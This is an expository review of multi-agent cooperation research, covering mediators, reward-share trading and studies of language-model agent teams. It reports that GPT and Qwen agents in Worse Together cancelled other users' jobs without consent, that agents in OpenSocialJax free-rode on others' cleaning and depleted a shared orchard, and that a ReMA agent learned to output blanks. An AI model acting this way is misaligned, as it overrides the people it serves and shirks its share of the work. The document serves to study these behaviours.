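Ivanov and colleagues let agents hand over their decisions instead of their rewards. Each agent either chooses its own action or commits to a mediator, a program that chooses for it. The mediator's choices can depend on which agents have committed.

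In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both commit, and defects on behalf of a single member:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 commits | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Committing never earns agent 1 less than defecting, and it earns 2 more if agent 2 also commits. Nobody has changed the agents' rewards or transferred any between them. In the experiment, which used a similar game, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, both agents committed about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when it acted for both.

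Free-riding reappears with three agents. In a public goods game, each agent can contribute 1, and the game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all three. A mediator that only maximises its members' total payoff will contribute for two members, since each gets back 4/3 for its 1. The third agent then gets 4/3 without contributing. If it joined and all three contributed, it would net only 1, so it stays out.

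Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints to the mediator's training. Members must do at least as well as they would outside, and outsiders must do no better than they would as members. The mediator's objective gives extra weight to whichever constraint it is violating. With two members in the three-agent game, the solution is to contribute 75% of the time. The outsider then expects exactly 1, the same as if it joined. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time, very close to this. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

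| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The unconstrained mediator had almost no effect in the larger groups. With ten agents, contributing benefits the members only if at least six join, and fewer than two joined on average.

A mediator that limits cooperation to discourage outsiders leaves its members worse off if someone stays out anyway. In the fishing example, a mediator acting for six countries could have each hold back its fleet at most two-thirds of the time to ensure that the seventh gains nothing by staying out. The six would then earn 2 each, instead of the 2.5 they would earn by always holding back. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) object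 to mediators that use their members to punish outsiders, because this tends to hurt everyone. Their mediator instead looks for actions that help some members without making any worse off. It greatly raised total reward in their experiments, and when its model of what agents wanted was wrong, results fell only to the level without a mediator.

The same trade-off would arise if the Speed Planner were open to any driver, because drivers behind a car that is smoothing traffic benefit whether or not they have joined. The planner could attract them only by smoothing traffic less until more had joined, which would also hurt its members.

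### What voluntary membership costs

Some outcomes with a high total are impossible if agents can refuse. In one test, mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but agent 2 can sacrifice itself, which gives agent 1 5 and agent 2 0. An unconstrained mediator learned to choose the sacrifice, since 5 is the highest total, and agent 2 almost never committed. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%. This made agent 2's expected payoff 1.2, slightly more than from mutual defection, and it committed 98% of the time.

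The highest total that agent 2 would accept is 4.5, from an even mixture of the two outcomes. A contract could achieve the full 5, because agent 1 could transfer a little more than 1 of its reward to agent 2. A mediator that can't transfer rewards between agents has to compensate agent 2 by sometimes choosing a less productive outcome. In Clean Up, the most productive benevolent groups left their poorest agent with nothing, so that agent's owner would have the same reason to refuse.

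The constrained mediator achieves more reward when agents commit to it for longer. In a ten-turn version of the three-agent public goods game, it achieved 0.478 of the possible reward when agents could leave after every turn, and 0.986 when they committed for all ten. Over a longer period, a gain in one turn can offset a loss in another. But an owner that commits for longer has to trust the mediator for longer, and needs some assurance that the others can't leave early either.

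Mediators still need a central party. In training, the mediator's critic receives the observations and rewards of all agents, including those outside the coalition. Once trained, the mediator controls the coalition's members directly, so no agent can pretend to commit and then defect. Ivanov and colleagues mention that cryptography might replace this trusted party, but they did not test it. They also did not cover groups of agents that leave together, or any game as complex as Clean Up.

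### Trading shares in each other's rewards

Reward exchange, described earlier, starts from a fixed agreement about how much everyone shares. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), agents can reach such an agreement by trading. Each agent starts with 100% of its own reward and can swap part of it for an equal percentage of another agent's.

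They compared several rules in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

| Rule | Total reward per round |
| --- | --- |
| Each agent keeps its own reward | −4 |
| The rules split all rewards equally | −2 |
| Each round, rewards are split only if both agents choose it | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
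| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

The third rule failed because each agent decided whether to share at the same time as it chose its move. An agent that plans to defect does better by refusing to share in that round. Under the trading rules, shares stay with their new owner until both agents agree to swap them back. An agent can't simply take back its shares when it wants to defect, so the trade works as a commitment even without a contract about behaviour.

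Agents that traded in blocks of 10% eventually kept about 40% of their own reward. With these payoffs, cooperation is dominant when agents keep less than two-thirds, so they gave away more than they needed to. Agents that traded in blocks of 50% learned slowly and moved towards mutual defection before they recovered.

In a small, two-agent version of Clean Up, each agent named the fraction of its own reward to keep, and the higher fraction applied to both. Either agent could therefore block sharing by choosing 100%. The agent that started near the river learned to clean, and the other learned to pick apples. Their total reached about 11, but Kölle and colleagues say it is unclear whether that level is stable. The map practically determined the roles, so this is an easier test than one in which the agents have to decide who cleans.

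Swapping equal percentages of reward avoids the need for prices, but it suits only agents that expect similar rewards. An owner whose agent earns ten times as much as its partner's would give up ten times what it received. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets prices. Willis and colleagues consider the need to value such stakes a drawback of trading, and prefer a single agreement that transfers fixed proportions of reward.

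### Learning how much to share

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, do without negotiation. Each agent controls how it divides its own reward among the group, and begins by keeping 99%. It then learns as follows:

1. It changes its division slightly at random and keeps the new one for a random number of training steps.
2. After each action, every agent broadcasts the reward it received, and each trains on the mixture that the current divisions give it.
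3. If an agent's return has fallen by the end of the trial, it moves its division in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves it alone.

Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy, the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Calculating this ratio exactly requires finding every equilibrium, so each agent instead reduces an upper bound that it can estimate from its own recent learning.

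The traffic example used to test D3C has four drivers and two routes. Each route has one road that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, which is consistent with the reported journey times. With two drivers on each route, the journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A shortcut that takes no time then connects the two roads that slow down with traffic. The first driver to use it needs 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, so everyone switches. All four drivers then use both of those roads and take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox. Selfish learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C agents came close to the best average.

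A city could get the same result by closing the shortcut, without changing any driver's objective. Gemp and colleagues mention that New York closed part of Broadway to traffic in 2009 to relieve congestion. A party that controls the roads but not the cars may therefore be able to remove a dilemma by changing the environment.

In a five-agent version of Clean Up, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish agents. Agents trained directly on the total reward always left two agents to clean while the other three ate. D3C agents took turns, and all earned some reward, so their owners would have more reason to keep taking part.

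Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that sharing neither creates nor destroys reward, not that every agent gains by taking part. To make such gains more likely, they start agents off almost selfish and penalise sharing. The method also relies on honest broadcasts and on owners training their agents on the mixed reward. Owners have a reason to do that if the shares are real payments, but not if they exist only in the training code.

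With two agents and real payments, an agent can gain by sharing its reward even if the other shares nothing. Suppose agent 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives half its reward to agent 1, which gives nothing back. Cooperating now adds 1.5 to what agent 1 receives from agent 2 and takes 1 from its own reward, so agent 1 cooperates. Agent 2 defects, earns 4 and keeps 2, twice what it would earn under mutual defection. If agent 1 also shares half, both cooperate and each earns 3.

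This doesn't work in the seven-agent game. Even if one agent gave its whole reward to another, the recipient would lose 1 by cooperating and get back only 0.5. Several agents have to start sharing together before any of them benefits, and agents that adjust their shares separately may never do so. D3C found the best outcome in a ten-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents there used exact gradients, which required each agent to know how its choices affected all the others' losses.

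## Do the findings carry over to language-model agents?

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour and learned everything from reward. An agent built on a large language model is already trained. It can plan, follow instructions and understand a message from an agent it has never met, so a team doesn't have to invent a way to communicate first. Its objective often comes from a prompt, so a user can change it by rewording a sentence. In many uses each agent also works for a different person, so nobody has full control of the group even if every agent runs the same model.

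### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves a whole group, with a team in which each agent serves one user. The coordinator is close to a central controller. They used up to five models, namely Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, and 77 scenarios in four environments:

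- API key: 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process. The budget can't cover all their jobs.
- Merge queue: four programmers each want a fix added to shared software before a deadline, but the machines that test the fixes can't get through them all.
- Clinic: urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to fit each one in. A team has 17 to 52 agents.
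- Personal assistant: 4 to 16 users share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table gives results for Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. The agents in these teams could send each other messages.

| Environment and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key: share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
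| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Personal assistant: special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

Teams that could not send messages fell to 7% and 2% in the API key environment and rarely honoured the special request. In the clinic, however, teams without messaging did at least as well as those that could send messages for four of the five models. For Opus 5, they scored 81.0% against 69.5%. All the clinic's agents could read shared patient notes, so they could pass on information without messages.

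### What the single agent could see

In one API key scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, but the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's jobs are routine, and he is happy to drop some. Rosa says hers can wait until Friday.

The coordinator's opening message contained all of this, so a sensible plan was easy to find: run all of Nadia's jobs, using 72 million tokens, and five of Viktor's, using 27 million, and drop the rest. Each separate agent received only its own user's request, though it could read a dashboard that listed every job, its owner and its token use. It had to ask to find out why another user's jobs mattered.

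In both arrangements, any agent could cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, although users who lost their jobs might not consider this cooperation.

### Information or incentives?

Replacing the coordinator with a team changes both what each agent knows and whom it serves. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving every agent all the requests, then telling some teams to serve the whole group and others to serve only their own users. Paliskara and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their main results don't show how much of the gap between the coordinator and the teams comes from missing information and how much from conflicting interests.

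The clinic experiment comes closest, because it varied how the information arrived. In half the scenarios, a patient gave all the facts about the urgency in one call, and in the other half, the facts were spread across two to five calls. The table shows how far the team trailed the coordinator, in percentage points.

| Model | Facts in one call | Facts scattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
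| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

For the first three models, scattered information accounts for most of the gap. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max had a similar gap whether or not the information was scattered. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents most often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Selfishness doesn't easily explain this, because an agent that cared only about its own caller would have moved the other patient.

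The API key results are more ambiguous. In teams of 4, 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents and 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 25% and 10% did. Every job started automatically, so an agent that did nothing kept its user's claim on the budget. Doing nothing could therefore be defection or just a lack of initiative. But Omar and Rosa had said they would give way, so an agent could have cancelled jobs while still serving either of them faithfully. I think this makes *Worse Together* better evidence about coordination than about social dilemmas.

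### Which fixes worked where

In the API key environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the team's score, by 13 to 57 percentage points, including versions that could only give advice. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in the tests with four and eight users. That comparison is a little unfair, because the lead was told to allocate the budget where it did the most good per token, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

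A lead without such guidance lowered the score in the hardest merge-queue scenario, from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. The agents mainly needed a common ranking. Their notes already told them to complete the most valuable set of fixes, but each had heard only its own user's case. When Opus 5 agents learned the release manager's order of priority, they reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95% when also told to drop the last fix.

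In the clinic, three instructions were enough to raise success above the coordinators' rates: book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before the call ends. With them, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators ran without these instructions.

The personal assistants often placed orders before reading their messages. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request made it into the order in 73% of these reruns for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without any change. Allowing only a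 lead agent to check out made almost no difference. Enforcing the rule on unread messages requires control of the ordering platform, but not of anyone's agent.

### Free-riding in a cleaning game

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in games that are clearly social dilemmas. They adapted Clean Up and Commons Harvest, added hidden rules and checked the incentives with Schelling diagrams. In their version of Clean Up, for example, agents must discover which ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and only 7 of the 16 pairs have any effect.

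Each team had five copies of one model and played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. Each agent saw its own reward and an 11-by-11-square window, and couldn't send messages. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents adapted by keeping notes, which they condensed into a short list of lessons after each trial.

Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with

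effective number of cleaners = 1 / (s1² + s2² + … + s5²)

where s1 is agent 1's share of all the cleaning, and so on. The number is 5 if everyone cleans equally and 2 if two agents do half each. It fell over the trials for seven of the eight models.

A fall can mean a sensible division of labour. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 teams continued to clean and earn a lot, so their agents had probably specialised. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash teams cleaned less in total and earned less, which is free-riding. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

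In the harvesting game, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Opus 5.5 agents worked out that they should let apples grow back, and their orchard lasted much longer than the other teams' orchards, especially in the second trial. After that trial, nearly all of them concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because others would take the apples. The Schelling diagram for Commons Harvest shows this same fear.

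Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one game. In the cleaning game, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except the Opus 5.5 team, but Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the harvesting game, Opus 5.5 stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the other models. These results match the earlier contrast between free-riders in Clean Up and defectors in open Harvest.

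These results come from three random seeds per model. The agents had individual rewards and private observations, so the results show that the dilemma persists in capable models, but they do not test a centralised remedy. An easy first test would be to show each agent the team's total score and tell it to maximise that.

### Training a team on a common reward

A developer that owns every agent can change their weights as well as their prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced multi-agent group relative policy optimisation, or MAGRPO, which trains a team on a common reward:

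1. The trainer draws a task and gives each agent its own prompt. In the coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function.
2. Each agent generates G responses. The trainer combines the agents' first responses into one joint answer, their second responses into another, and so on.
3. Each joint answer gets a single reward. In tasks with several turns, the agents then receive feedback and respond again.
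4. The trainer adds up the rewards from each turn onwards to get a return R(g) for joint answer g, and subtracts the group's average:

A(g) = R(g) − [R(1) + … + R(G)] / G

5. It makes every agent's part of answer g more likely if A(g) is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The group's average return takes the place of a critic. If four joint answers have returns of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. Both agents get +1 for the last answer, even if one of them wrote all the useful code.

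The table shows the percentage of tests that the programs passed. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems. Liu and colleagues built CoopHumanEval from problems that split naturally into parts.

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model with 7 billion parameters | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3-billion-parameter agents, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
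| The same two agents after MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The same two agents after MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training on the common reward taught the two agents to work together, raising their one-turn scores by 19 and 31 points. It is less clear whether the team beats one larger model. With one turn each, the trained team did worse than the trained single model on HumanEval and better on CoopHumanEval. The multi-turn team also received error reports, which the single model did not, so comparing those two is not a fair test.

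In two writing tasks, MAGRPO teams scored 94.5% and 93.1%, compared with 36.7% and 44.9% for an untrained larger model. But the reward measured lengths, shared vocabulary and linking words, so a high score is little evidence of good writing. The same group's follow-up, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also trained the larger model, which then scored 91.7% on summaries, close to the team's 93.5%. The team's remaining advantage was speed, at 1.8 seconds per response instead of 4.1.

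### Central critics for language models

The follow-up compared MAGRPO, which has no critic, with two methods that use critics. One gives each agent a critic that receives that agent's own history, while the other uses a central critic that receives every agent's history. All three methods use the same common reward, so the differences come from how well the agents learn rather than from different goals. The building scores measure how closely a structure in the video game Minecraft matches its specification.

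| Task | MAGRPO, no critic | Separate critics | Central critic | One larger trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Article introductions | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Coding, tests passed | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 62.5 |
| Building letters | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 | 49.8 |
| Building a house under attack | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

The central critic hardly mattered in the writing tasks, which have one turn and an informative reward. In coding, it reached the same final performance as MAGRPO, but in about 2,000 training steps instead of 5,000. It helped most in building letters, which takes four turns.

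MAGRPO is expensive over several turns because every response branches into a new group. For n agents, K responses per turn and H turns, the number of model calls per episode is

n·K·(K^H − 1)/(K − 1)

Two agents with four turns need 680 calls if K is 4 and 60 if K is 2. Liu and colleagues therefore used K = 2 in Minecraft, which made the estimates noisier.

The separate critics instead lagged behind teammates that were still learning, so they never became accurate enough for the theoretical equivalence with a central critic to hold. This result supports central critics more strongly than most of the classical benchmarks did, though it applies to teams that already share a reward. The single larger model had only one turn in every task, so feedback may explain part of the team's lead over it in coding and lettering.

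*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) avoids using a critic because critics are difficult and resource-intensive to learn, and because a critic trained on an inaccurate reward model passes the errors on to the agents. It also describes methods that learn a value for each action, such as VDN, as typically ineffective for language models, which choose among an enormous number of possible responses.

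### Lazy language models

Language-model teams can also develop lazy agents, just as footballers judged only by their team's total goals can become lazy. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent guides a reasoning agent. After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank outputs, which left the work to its partner and led to wrong answers.

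The researchers measured laziness by hiding one step from the model's attention and checking how much the later steps changed. By this measure, the reasoning agent contributed substantially less than its partner, an imbalance that was absent before training. They report a gain of only 0.6 points, which they take as a sign of shortcuts rather than better reasoning. The inactive agents in *Worse Together* look similar, but nobody had trained them on a shared reward, so a language model can leave the work to others without having learned to do so from such a reward.

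Researchers are trying familiar methods on language-model agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes one that adds Shapley-value credit to the team reward. Another rescales the advantages separately for each agent, after its designers found that single-agent group-relative training was unstable in teams. In a method Amato describes, a separate language model reads the record of an episode and assigns each agent a numerical credit at every step. This needs no simulator, but the quality of the credit depends on the model's judgement.

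### One agent against a team with the same compute

A party that owns all the agents and can pool what they know may not need a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), a Stanford study, compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required several linked facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

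| Token limit | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Best team design on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Their theoretical argument is short. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that team members pass on, and Y the right answer. The messages are made from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

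I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as a team that has to answer from the messages.

Teams can sometimes do better than a single agent because real models don't use everything they read. Teams also did better with a limit of 100 tokens, at which a single agent barely reasons. Teams whose agents worked in sequence did better when Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the context or replaced 70% of it with random tokens, but not when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. On the harder questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, a debate between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% and a single copy scored 41.9%. The single copy's score rose to 45.5% when it was asked to analyse the question for longer. The study covers only text questions, and it limited how much the systems could think without making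 them use the full limit.

Other tasks give more varied results. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) held prompts, tools and compute constant across 260 configurations. An earlier version with 180 experiments found effects ranging from an 81% improvement to a 70% drop, depending on the task, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that two agents sharing programming work did worse than one.

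Extra computation doesn't explain the coordinator's lead in *Worse Together* either. One pass through 74 of the scenarios took about 5.4 billion tokens across all arrangements, and the teams with messaging used 3.4 billion of those. But a coordinator has to read every user's request. Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes someone can put all the information in one place, and patients or competing companies may have good reasons not to allow that.
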